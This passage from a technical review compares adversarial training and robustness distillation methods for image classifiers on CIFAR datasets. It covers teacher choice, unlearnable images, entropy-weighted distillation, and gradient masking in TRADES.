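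This is the most direct evidence that softness matters in its own right. Mixing also shrinks the teacher's share of the target, so some of the effect could come from losing the teacher's information about wrong classes, although a simple mixture scales down the probabilities of those classes without changing their ratios.

How softness is distributed across classes matters too. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) compared two label smoothing schemes, neither of which used a teacher. One used a coefficient of 0.2 for every class, and the other used 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. With ten classes and the usual definition of label smoothing, the first scheme gives the correct class a probability of 0.82, while the second gives it 0.955 for hard classes and 0.685 for easy ones. The second scheme reduced the differences in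 robustness between classes.

That result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that softer labels on hard images raise robust accuracy, but the goals differ. Sharper labels can help a weak class compete with the others, while softer labels on individual hard images can prevent memorisation and raise average robust accuracy. A single smoothing coefficient for the whole dataset can't achieve either goal.

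*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that there is still no unified explanation of why smoothed labels both raise peak robustness and reduce robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* offers a partial explanation, which is that confident targets on images the student can't learn robustly force it to memorise noise. One of its experiments used two checkpoints from a single adversarial training run as self-teachers. The checkpoint with the best robust accuracy reduced the student's overfitting, and the last checkpoint made it worse.

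The two teachers share an architecture, a training set and a loss, but the last one has had longer to fit the training images, so it probably gives more confident labels on the hard ones. It is also less robust on test images, so the comparison again changes both softness and robustness. Training the teacher adversarially is clearly not enough by itself to make its labels useful.

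## Why do some robust teachers produce weak students?

A more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. Some of the most robust teachers available produce students weaker than a network trained with TRADES and no teacher.

### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD and six teachers. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

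| Teacher | Teacher: robust | Student: clean | Student: robust, best checkpoint | Student: robust, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 81.14% | 50.75% | 50.65% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 81.96% | 50.64% | 50.61% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 82.19% | 50.80% | 50.29% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 83.36% | 50.49% | 50.50% |
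| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 82.96% | 50.27% | 50.04% |

The WideResNet-34-10 teacher produces the best student. The two larger teachers are about four points more robust than that network, but their students are at least one point less robust than its student. Zi and colleagues call this robust saturation. They think that beyond a certain size, the teacher becomes too complex for the student to learn from, so they recommend a moderately large one.

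The effect is small. The teachers differ by 8.0 points but their students differ by only 1.2, and the three ResNet teachers produce almost equally robust students. Under 20-step PGD with the TRADES settings, the WideResNet-34-20's student is only 0.09 points behind the best student.

The teachers' training also changes with their size. Zi and colleagues used TRADES for the four smaller teachers but took the two largest from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. The drop could therefore come from how those two networks were trained. Testing the complexity explanation requires teachers of the same size trained differently.

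### Fifteen teachers for one student

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* tests this by distilling fifteen robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard into a ResNet-18, using RSLAD and five other methods. The table shows nine of the teachers, each named after the first author of the work that produced it. The Chen teacher is unrelated to the learned smoothing of Chen, Zhang and colleagues. The last column gives the share of training images on which attacks against the student also affect the teacher.

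| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher: robust | RSLAD student: robust | Transferable attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sehwag | ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 45.33% | 37% |
| Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% | 49.56% | 65% |
| Dai | WideResNet-28-10 | 61.55% | 42.28% | 22% |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 15% |
| Cui | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.73% | 49.07% | 54% |
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98% |
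| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 68% |
| Wang | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 47.38% | 37% |
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 20% |

Teacher size alone can't explain these results. The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same architecture, yet their students range from 41.08% to 49.56%. The Sehwag teacher has the same architecture as the student and produces a weaker student than the Rebuffi teacher, which has 24 times as many weights. The best student again comes from a WideResNet-34-10, the Chen teacher, but it is the only one of that size among the fifteen, so this is weak evidence about size.

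The teacher's robustness doesn't predict the student's either. Across all fifteen teachers, the correlation between the teacher's and the RSLAD student's accuracy under AutoAttack is about −0.2. In the same experiments, a network trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%, higher than four of the nine students in the table.

These failures are much larger than the one Zi and colleagues saw, and they develop differently during training. With the Gowal teacher, the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD falls by 7.0 points between its best and last checkpoints. In the six-teacher experiment, the students of the two largest teachers lose almost nothing late in training. Robust overfitting can therefore explain the large failures but not the original robust saturation, which may be partly due to training recipes and noise.

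### A model with features the student can't see

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* argues that a teacher causes overfitting when it gives confident labels to images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. The paper supports this partly with a proof for a simplified two-class problem (y = +1 or y = −1).

Each image consists of several patches, and each patch is a vector of d numbers. One patch contains the signal, and the others contain random noise. In most training images the signal patch is α·y·u, where u is a fixed direction and α is the signal's strength. In a few images it is α·y·v, where v is perpendicular to u. The student is a two-layer network whose score can be written as

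f(x) = Σ over filters r and patches p of ⟨w_r, x_p⟩³

The sign of the score is the predicted class. The direction v stands for a robust feature that a large network can represent and a small one can't. Every filter w_r stays perpendicular to v throughout training, so the student can't detect v. In this model, "learnable" images contain u and "unlearnable" images contain v.

The model has two robust teachers, both confident on learnable images. The "bad" teacher can detect v, so it is also confident and correct on unlearnable images. The "good" teacher can't detect v, so it gives each class a probability of 1/2 on those images. The bad teacher is the better classifier, and is called bad only because of its effect on this student.

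Write z = y·f(x') for the student's margin on the adversarial image, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for its probability of the correct class, and q for the teacher's probability of the correct class on the clean image. The distillation loss and its gradient are

loss = −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(z))

∂loss/∂z = σ(z) − q

This is the familiar difference between prediction and target. On an unlearnable image, the student starts with a margin near zero, so σ(z) is about 0.5:

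| Target on an unlearnable image | q | Gradient at z = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bad teacher | almost 1 | almost −0.5 |
| Good teacher | 0.5 | 0 |

With a hard label or the bad teacher, the gradient keeps increasing the margin. The filters can't respond to v, so they can increase it only by responding to that image's noise patches. With the good teacher, the student's initial uncertainty already matches the target, and the noise has no consistent effect on the filters.

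Learnable images don't cause this problem because the student learns u early. Its margins then grow, and the gradients from those images shrink before the filters fit much noise.

The main theorems hold with high probability, and in every case the student learns u. If the training set contains only learnable images, or if the teacher is good, the robust error on new learnable images goes to zero. If the set contains unlearnable images and training uses hard labels or a bad teacher, the student memorises the noise of at least one of them, and its robust error on new learnable images is at least about 1/2. The guarantee for the good teacher covers a limited number of training steps, but more than memorisation takes in the cases where it occurs.

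Memorising one image can do so much damage because the attacker knows the weights. The noise in a new image is unrelated to the memorised noise, so clean predictions remain correct. But the attacker can add a little of the memorised pattern to the new image, and because the image has many dimensions, the small changes add up to a response that outweighs the signal.

### How far the model is from CIFAR-10

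The proof requires several assumptions that CIFAR-10 doesn't meet:

- The dimension d must be at least roughly the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images that is 2.5 billion, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 values.
- The number of unlearnable images must lie between a constant and a multiple of log d, which allows only a handful. On CIFAR-10, the paper counts thousands.
- The training attack may change only the signal patch. On an unlearnable image the student can't detect that patch, so the attack has no effect on it.
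- The bad teacher's margin must grow with d, which makes its labels practically hard. The theorems don't cover a teacher that gives an unlearnable image a probability of, say, 0.8.

A simulation suggests that the result doesn't depend on all of these conditions. With 200 training images and d = 100, far below the required dimension, students trained on hard labels or with the bad teacher reached 100% robust training accuracy, but their robust test accuracy collapsed. Students of the good teacher kept high robust test accuracy for every share of unlearnable images.

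The assumption that the student can't represent v is harder to defend. The Sehwag teacher has the same architecture as the student, so the student can represent any feature that the teacher can. The same applies to the self-distillation experiment, in which a network's last checkpoint was a worse teacher than its best one. The gradient argument still works in these cases, because it needs only a confident teacher and an image that the student can't learn robustly from its own training data. Limited student capacity can cause this mismatch, but so can a teacher that has memorised the image or trained on additional data.

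### Finding unlearnable images on CIFAR-10

To find unlearnable images, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each. It then attacked the training images with 10-step PGD, using each network's most robust checkpoint. An image counts as unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack. The other columns count images that a single method gets wrong with all ten seeds.

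| Network | Standard adversarial | ARD, Chen teacher | ARD, Gowal teacher | All 60 networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 13,898 | 11,926 | 13,357 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 8,360 | 10,464 | 8,047 | 5,217 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2,608 | 9,682 | 2,579 | 1,559 |

The paper concludes from the last column that larger networks can learn more images robustly, but the other columns suggest that the WideResNet may also have memorised some of those images by its best checkpoint. With the Chen teacher, it misclassifies nearly as many images as the ResNet-18 does. With hard labels or the confident Gowal teacher, it misclassifies just under a third as many. Performance on training images can't distinguish robust learning from memorisation.

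The experiments on how these images affect a student are stronger. In one, ResNet-18 networks trained on learnable CIFAR-10 images, with up to 20% of them replaced by unlearnable ones. As that share rose, robust test accuracy fell for standard adversarial training and for distillation from the Gowal teacher, but stayed stable for distillation from the Chen teacher. The Chen teacher's student also did not reach 100% robust training accuracy, as one would expect if it did not fit the unlearnable images.

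In another experiment, the labels of the unlearnable images were randomly shuffled before standard adversarial training. The network fitted nearly all of these wrong labels, yet its robust test accuracy changed over training in the same way as with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced robust test accuracy. So the correct labels of the unlearnable images taught the network almost nothing that helped on other images. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that removing the hardest images raises robust accuracy.

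The model's predictions also hold for individual test images. Between the best and last checkpoints of standard adversarial training, a ResNet-18 lost robustness on 10.2% of test images and gained it on 3.3%. Without an attack, it still correctly classified over 95% of the images on which it had lost robustness, so it had kept the features needed to recognise them.

The theory also predicts that a very confident teacher is no better than hard labels. In the fifteen-teacher experiments, the results with the Gowal teacher matched this prediction almost exactly. Standard adversarial training reached 84.27% clean and 40.85% robust accuracy, and ARD with that teacher reached 84.39% and 40.79%.

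### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

The paper proposes choosing a teacher with high entropy on unlearnable images. Training 60 networks to find those images would take a lot of compute, so the paper instead uses the images that a single adversarially trained network misclassifies under attack. Across a wide collection of public teachers, the teacher's average entropy on adversarial versions of these images has a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy.

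The criterion uses the entropy of the teacher's prediction on an image made to fool another network, whereas the student in the theory learns from the teacher's prediction on the clean image, as in ARD and RSLAD. A teacher could be confident on the clean image x and uncertain on the adversarial image x', so the correlation supports the theory only indirectly.

The paper then compares a Gowal WideResNet-70-16, with an entropy of 0.06, and a Chen WideResNet-34-20, with an entropy of 1.88 out of a possible 2.30. Averaged over five distillation methods, students of the uncertain Chen teacher end training with 54.97% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while students of the confident Gowal teacher end with 42.46%. The average drop from the best checkpoint is 0.53 points for the Chen teacher's students and 7.23 points for the Gowal teacher's.

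If the falls refer to the same attack, adding them back gives 55.50% and 49.69% at the best checkpoints. Late overfitting then accounts for slightly more than half of the 12.5-point gap, and the other 5.8 points are already present at the best checkpoints. Early stopping would recover much of the lost robustness, but a confident teacher would still produce the weaker student.

Results at different attack sizes also suggest that unlearnable images contribute to the difference between students. At ε = 2/255, only 38 images are unlearnable for a ResNet-18, and the student of the Chen WideResNet-34-10 is 0.7 points more robust than the student of the Gowal WideResNet-28-10. At ε = 8/255, the unlearnable images number 5,217 and the difference is 13.6 points. But any two robust networks will differ less under a weaker attack, so these results can't show that the unlearnable images cause the whole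 difference. A more direct test would keep the Gowal teacher and flatten its labels only on those images.

### Measuring whether attacks transfer

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes the problem through the attack. Let x' be the adversarial image made against the student and x'_T one made against the teacher. The attack on the student counts as transferable if

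KL(T(x') ‖ T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x') ‖ T(x'_T))

That is, the student's adversarial image x' must bring the teacher's prediction closer to the one it makes on its own adversarial image x'_T than to the one it makes on the clean image x. For example, suppose the teacher predicts (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) on x, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on x'_T and (0.5, 0.42, 0.08) on x'. The left side is 0.087 and the right side is 0.020, so the attack is transferable even though the teacher still classifies x' correctly. The measure therefore tests whether the attack shifts the teacher's prediction, which is a weaker condition than causing a misclassification.

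Across the fifteen teachers, the share of transferable attacks has a correlation of about 0.9 with the RSLAD student's robust accuracy. But measuring it requires an already distilled student, so it is less useful for choosing a teacher in advance. The later paper treats a lack of transferable attacks as a symptom of failure and the confident labels as the cause.

One experiment in the earlier paper supports that reading. A student first trained with the Bartoldson teacher for 90 epochs. The training images were then split by whether the attack transferred, and the student continued training on one of the two groups or on all images.

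| Images used after epoch 90 | Number | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |

Training on fewer than a tenth of the images gives almost the same robust accuracy as training on all of them. But dropping the non-transferable images didn't raise robust accuracy, as it should have if they were simply harmful. The paper attributes this to having too few images left for adversarial training, which is plausible. It therefore gives the non-transferable images less weight instead of removing them.

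### IAD and AdaAD

Two older methods change the teacher's signal in other ways. With γ for the exponent, IAD's outer loss is

T_y(x')^γ · KL(T^τ(x) ‖ S^τ(x')) + (1 − T_y(x')^γ) · KL(S^τ(x) ‖ S^τ(x'))

T_y(x') is the teacher's probability for the true class on the adversarial image. If it is 0.8 and γ = 1, the teacher's clean prediction gets 80% of the weight and the student's own clean prediction gets 20%. The method still uses hard labels in the attack, which maximises the student's cross-entropy to y, and in the weight, which requires knowing the true class.

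IAD protects the student from a teacher that is wrong on x', but not from one that is overconfident. A very robust teacher resists attacks on the student, so T_y(x'), the probability it gives the correct class, stays near 1 and IAD becomes nearly identical to ARD. With the Gowal WideResNet-28-10 as teacher, IAD reaches 40.70% under AutoAttack and ARD reaches 40.79%.

AdaAD uses KL(T(x') ‖ S(x')) in both the attack and the outer loss, without hard labels. The attack searches for the point where the two networks' predictions differ most, and the student then learns to match the teacher's prediction there. This target can be softer than T(x) when the attack also lowers the teacher's confidence.

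When Zi and colleagues took RSLAD's targets from x', robust accuracy fell. The fifteen-teacher experiments contradict that result. AdaAD, which takes its targets from x', beats RSLAD under AutoAttack with every teacher, by 0.1 to 3.6 points in the same set-up. The RSLAD version in these experiments has no clean KL term, which may put it at a slight disadvantage. AdaAD also doesn't solve the problem of poor teachers, since its students' accuracy still ranges from 42.87% to 53.24%.

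### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* proposes sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), which multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of T(x'). It uses this entropy because it is already available, while computing x'_T for every image would be slow. If the teacher predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on x', the weight is 0.11, and if it predicts (0.5, 0.42, 0.08), the weight is 0.91. Images on which the teacher stays confident under attack therefore hardly affect the student.

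The paper motivates this weight with a lower bound. Call the left side of the transferability condition minus the right side the transfer score, and let m be the smallest probability in T(x'_T). Then

transfer score ≥ H(T(x')) + log m

The paper acknowledges that the bound can be vacuous for overconfident teachers, but the problem is not limited to them. With C classes, the entropy is at most log C and m is at most 1/C, so the right side is never above zero. The bound therefore can't identify a transferable attack except when both predictions are uniform, and the case for the entropy weight is purely empirical.

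The SAAD-C variant adds β · (1 − w) · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)), where w is the entropy divided by log C. This term gives more weight to the clean versions of images that have little weight in the main loss, so that the student can still learn to classify them without an attack. Both versions make little use of hard labels. To avoid running the teacher at every PGD step, SAAD approximates how the teacher's logit for the true class changes with the image, and it needs the hard label y to pick that logit.

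The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Where the hard label enters | Chen WideResNet-34-20 | Bartoldson WideResNet-94-16 | Gowal WideResNet-28-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSLAD | nowhere | 84.12% / 50.58% | 84.28% / 44.42% | 83.83% / 40.57% |
| IAD | attack, weight | 84.64% / 48.67% | 84.43% / 41.80% | 84.28% / 40.70% |
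| AdaAD | nowhere | 85.10% / 52.43% | 85.07% / 44.55% | 85.04% / 43.27% |
| SAAD | attack | 85.78% / 52.69% | 84.27% / 50.34% | 83.69% / 50.35% |
| SAAD-C | attack | not reported | 85.54% / 50.14% | 86.39% / 49.72% |

With the two confident teachers, SAAD's robust accuracy is 5.9 and 9.8 points higher than RSLAD's, at about the same clean accuracy. With a MobileNetV2 student, robust accuracy is 7.3 and 6.5 points higher, but clean accuracy is 1.2 and 2.8 points lower. On CIFAR-100, with a different teacher, SAAD's robust accuracy is 4.9 points higher than RSLAD's and its clean accuracy is 2.4 points higher.

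Entropy weighting accounts for only part of these gains. SAAD also builds on AdaAD, adds the IGDM term, which matches how the two networks' outputs change between x and x', and averages the student's weights over the second half of training. AdaAD with IGDM reaches 44.94% with the Bartoldson teacher, so the entropy weights, the weight averaging and the faster attack together add 5.4 points. Weight averaging by itself reduces robust overfitting, which is the main problem with these teachers.

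Choosing another teacher works about as well as using SAAD. Plain RSLAD with the Chen WideResNet-34-20 is slightly more robust than SAAD with either confident teacher. But according to the paper, one often can't choose the teacher or doesn't know in advance whether it will work. SAAD is most useful in those cases, since it also does no harm with the Chen teacher.

### Two teachers, or a teacher that learns from its student

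Multi-teacher distillation aims mainly at clean accuracy. It takes clean targets from a naturally trained teacher N and adversarial targets from a robust teacher T. Written in the form of RSLAD's loss, this gives

outer loss = (1 − α) · KL(N(x) ‖ S(x)) + α · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x'))

Both of RSLAD's terms reach zero when the student predicts T(x) everywhere in the ball, but here the natural teacher N and the robust teacher T give conflicting targets. If N predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and T predicts (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), a student that gives the same prediction on x and x' can't match both. At α = 0.5 its best prediction is the average, (0.84, 0.13, 0.03), so α again sets a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The loss contains no hard label, but a natural teacher's predictions on its training images are nearly hard, so the clean term resembles ARD's when α is below 1.

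Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, change the teacher itself. Their method, cyclic adversarial robustness distillation, has three stages:

1. Distil a student from the robust teacher with an existing method, AdaAD by default.
2. Freeze the student and train the teacher on the student's predictions.
3. Freeze the refined teacher and continue training the same student with the original method.

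The second stage uses two altered images. The first, x_inv, is an inverse adversarial example: a point in the ball that lowers the student's cross-entropy to the true label. The second, x_adv, is the point that maximises KL(S(x) ‖ T(x_adv)), where the teacher differs most from the student's clean prediction. The teacher then minimises

KL(S(x) ‖ T(x_adv)) + λ · KL(S(x_inv) ‖ T(x))

With AdaAD as the base method, the hard label is used only to find x_inv. Using x_inv makes the student's feedback more accurate but can't guarantee a correct prediction. If the student gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.9 for cat, x_inv, the best point in the ball, may only lower this to 0.7, and the teacher then learns from a wrong label.

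CARD could address the mismatch that *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes. A student is usually uncertain on images it can't learn, so training the teacher on the student's predictions should make the teacher less confident on those images. But the inverse adversarial step works against this by raising the student's confidence in the true class. Measuring the teacher's entropy on unlearnable images before and after the second stage would show which effect is larger.

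Li and colleagues report higher robust accuracy than the base method in most settings, across three datasets and several architectures, while clean accuracy mostly stays the same. The third stage also trains the student for longer, so a fair baseline would train the student for the same total time with the unrefined teacher.

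## How do the four losses compare on clean and robust accuracy?

Zi and colleagues compared three of the four losses with standard adversarial training on two small student models and two datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
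| Standard adversarial | 83.38% / 45.83% | 57.46% / 21.79% | 82.48% / 46.32% | 56.85% / 24.71% |
| TRADES | 81.93% / 49.23% | 55.23% / 23.94% | 80.57% / 47.17% | 56.20% / 24.16% |
| ARD | 83.93% / 49.19% | 60.64% / 25.65% | 83.20% / 48.34% | 59.83% / 25.53% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% / 51.49% | 57.74% / 26.70% | 83.40% / 50.17% | 58.97% / 26.12% |

RSLAD has the highest robust accuracy in every column. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 to 2.8 points higher than that of TRADES and never lower than that of standard training. TRADES usually has lower clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than standard training, but for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 it is slightly worse on both.

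ARD and RSLAD mostly trade one measure for the other. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RSLAD gains 2.3 points of robust accuracy over ARD and loses 0.55 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gains only 1.05 points and loses 2.9. Suppose an attacker as strong as AutoAttack alters a share q of the images. The CIFAR-100 students then classify these shares correctly:

ARD: 60.64 − 34.99·q

RSLAD: 57.74 − 31.04·q

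On CIFAR-100, RSLAD is a better choice than ARD only if more than 73% of inputs are adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is 19%.

### What the benchmark leaves uneven

Zi and colleagues include MART in their table of losses but not in their results. They also trained RSLAD for longer than the other methods. With equal training length, RSLAD's lead over ARD fell to 1.8 points, but they tested this only with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. RSLAD's lead on CIFAR-100 is smaller and may be partly due to the extra 100 epochs.

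The choice of checkpoint also affects clean and robust accuracy. Zi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, which favours robustness over clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ARD's MobileNetV2 student has 59.83% clean and 25.53% robust accuracy at that checkpoint, compared with 61.66% and 24.34% at the end of training.

ARD and RSLAD also need a teacher, and the comparison leaves out the compute needed to train it. The CIFAR-10 teacher has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the CIFAR-100 teacher has 60.86% and 30.03%. Both teachers are more robust than all of their students, and at the checkpoints in the table they are also more accurate on clean images. Distillation is therefore mainly useful when the teacher is too large or too slow to deploy.

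### MART and TRADES under AutoAttack

An independent comparison that includes MART comes from Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*. They trained all methods for 110 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay, set β = 6 for TRADES and MART, and averaged three runs. They propose a method of their own, but have no obvious stake in how TRADES ranks against MART. These are their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255:

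| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 82.92% | 51.81% | 50.34% | 48.51% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 51.88% | 49.33% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 52.83% | 48.66% | 46.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard adversarial | 87.49% | 55.81% | 54.37% | 52.03% | 50.96% |
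| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 57.15% | 56.17% | 53.61% | 51.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 82.78% | 58.47% | 57.47% | 53.21% | 50.89% |

MART has the highest accuracy under PGD with both networks, as in the MART paper, but under AutoAttack it trails TRADES and matches standard training. It also has the lowest clean accuracy. The MART paper reported that MART beat TRADES by 5.3 points with ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD. With equal training, MART leads TRADES by 1.5 points under 10-step PGD and trails it by 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

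MART loses its lead when the attack changes from PGD to CW. For ResNet-18, going from 10 to 100 PGD steps lowers MART's robust accuracy by 0.8 points, so the shorter attack was not the main problem. Going from PGD-100 to CW lowers it by 4.2 points, compared with 2.6 for TRADES and 1.8 for standard training. From CW to AutoAttack, all three lose between 1.7 and 2.0 points. PGD maximises the cross-entropy, as does MART's training attack, but CW uses a different loss. Some of MART's apparent robustness therefore holds only against attacks on the cross-entropy.

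On harder datasets, MART is more robust than TRADES under AutoAttack but much less accurate on clean images. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, MART has 49.83% clean and 25.00% robust accuracy, compared with 55.39% and 24.51% for TRADES. Standard training scores higher than TRADES on both measures, with 56.56% and 25.02%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, MART is 0.6 points more robust than TRADES and 7.1 points less accurate on clean images.

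The ranking of the networks trained with 500,000 unlabelled images also reverses under AutoAttack. In the MART paper's comparison, MART had 65.04% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack and robust self-training with TRADES had 63.10%. RobustBench lists 56.29% under AutoAttack for MART's WideResNet-28-10 and 59.53% for the robust self-training network. MART's clean accuracy differs between the two sources (86.30% and 87.50%), so they may not describe exactly the same weights, but different weights would not easily explain MART's drop of nearly nine points between the two attacks.

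TRADES loses less accuracy, with its WideResNet-34-10 falling from 56.61% under 20-step PGD to 53.08% under AutoAttack. The ranking of TRADES, ARD and RSLAD reported by Zi and colleagues also stays mostly the same under AutoAttack. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RSLAD leads ARD by 1.7 points under PGD and by 2.3 under AutoAttack, while ARD's half-point lead over TRADES under PGD disappears under AutoAttack.

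### When TRADES looks more robust than it is

TRADES can fail much more severely with some random seeds. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the seed between runs. A normal run reached 24.41% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another run seemed better under PGD, at 28.72%, but reached only 10.42% under AutoAttack.

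Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.15%. An attack that uses only the network's outputs should not beat one that uses its weights. When it does, the likely cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Li, Liang and colleagues call a run unstable when its accuracy under PGD is at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs at a learning rate of 0.1.

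| β | CIFAR-100, batch of 128 | CIFAR-100, batch of 256 | CIFAR-100, batch of 512 | CIFAR-10, batch of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 |

Small β, small batches, high learning rates and many classes make the failure more likely. With β = 3 and a batch of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the number of failed runs from ten to none. These runs kept the learning rate constant, though it is usually reduced during training. When it was reduced, all three runs at β = 1 still failed, averaging 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack, but none of the three at β = 3 did.

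The robust accuracy reported for the usual setting of β = 6 on CIFAR-10 therefore looks reliable. Zhang and colleagues measured the low end of their β sweep only with PGD, so those results are less certain. Choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy makes the problem worse, because it favours checkpoints whose robustness PGD overestimates.

To detect masking during training, Li, Liang and colleagues use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further an attack could still raise the loss ℓ from the point x' where it stopped:

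FOSC(x') = max over x'' in B(x) of ⟨x'' − x', ∇ℓ(x')⟩

Suppose a single pixel value may move by up to 0.03 in either direction, and the loss has a slope of 2 at x'. If the attack moved the pixel 0.01 in the direction that increases the loss, it could have gone 0.02 further, so FOSC is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. If it moved the full 0.03 in that direction, FOSC is 0. In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply within one epoch, while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

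Li, Liang and colleagues attribute the masking to the KL term. The attack raises the divergence between the clean and adversarial predictions and the update lowers it, so the network can learn to defeat this attack instead of becoming robust. In some epochs the network classified the perturbed training images better than the clean ones. When the failure began, the gradient of the KL term spiked, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

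But a larger β makes the failure less common, which suggests that the KL term isn't the whole cause. Perhaps a weak KL penalty lets the cross-entropy term create a jagged loss surface where the training attack gets stuck, though the experiments don't test this.

Some runs recovered on their own after a large weight update, so the proposed remedy triggers one. Whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold, training adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, and the high-FOSC checkpoint can't be selected.

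| Runs on CIFAR-100, β = 3 | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Unstable seeds with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The remedy restores normal robustness with little extra computation, because validation already computes the adversarial examples that FOSC needs. Setting β to 6 and testing with AutoAttack would also avoid most of the problem. Adversarial weight perturbation didn't help, although one might expect it to smooth the loss surface.

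Zi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 student models pass the same test. With ResNet-18, accuracy under Square Attack is 55.13% for TRADES, 56.89% for ARD and 57.90% for RSLAD, and each model scores higher than it does under 20-step PGD. Gradient masking of this kind doesn't explain how the methods rank in these results.

### Training settings against losses

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, TRADES beats standard adversarial training under AutoAttack by 3.4 points in Zi and colleagues' results, but by only 0.9 in Wang, Ye and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-100, TRADES is 2.2 points ahead in the first paper and 0.5 behind in the second, mainly because standard adversarial training scores 25.02% in the second paper, up from 21.79% in the first. Both papers use the same losses, so the difference must come from the training settings.

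One candidate is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update. Zi and colleagues list 0.0002, while Wang, Ye and colleagues use 0.0005, following *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Pang and colleagues examined the code of tens of methods and found their basic settings highly inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, which is larger than any difference between methods in Zi and colleagues' table.

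Pang and colleagues also looked at batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance. In training mode, the layer computes these from the current batch and updates a running average. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored average. If the attack runs in training mode, every PGD step updates that average with statistics from intermediate adversarial images. Running the attack in evaluation mode avoids this, and Pang and colleagues found that it raises clean accuracy with comparable robustness. Papers rarely mention this choice, although it can affect a comparison of clean accuracy.

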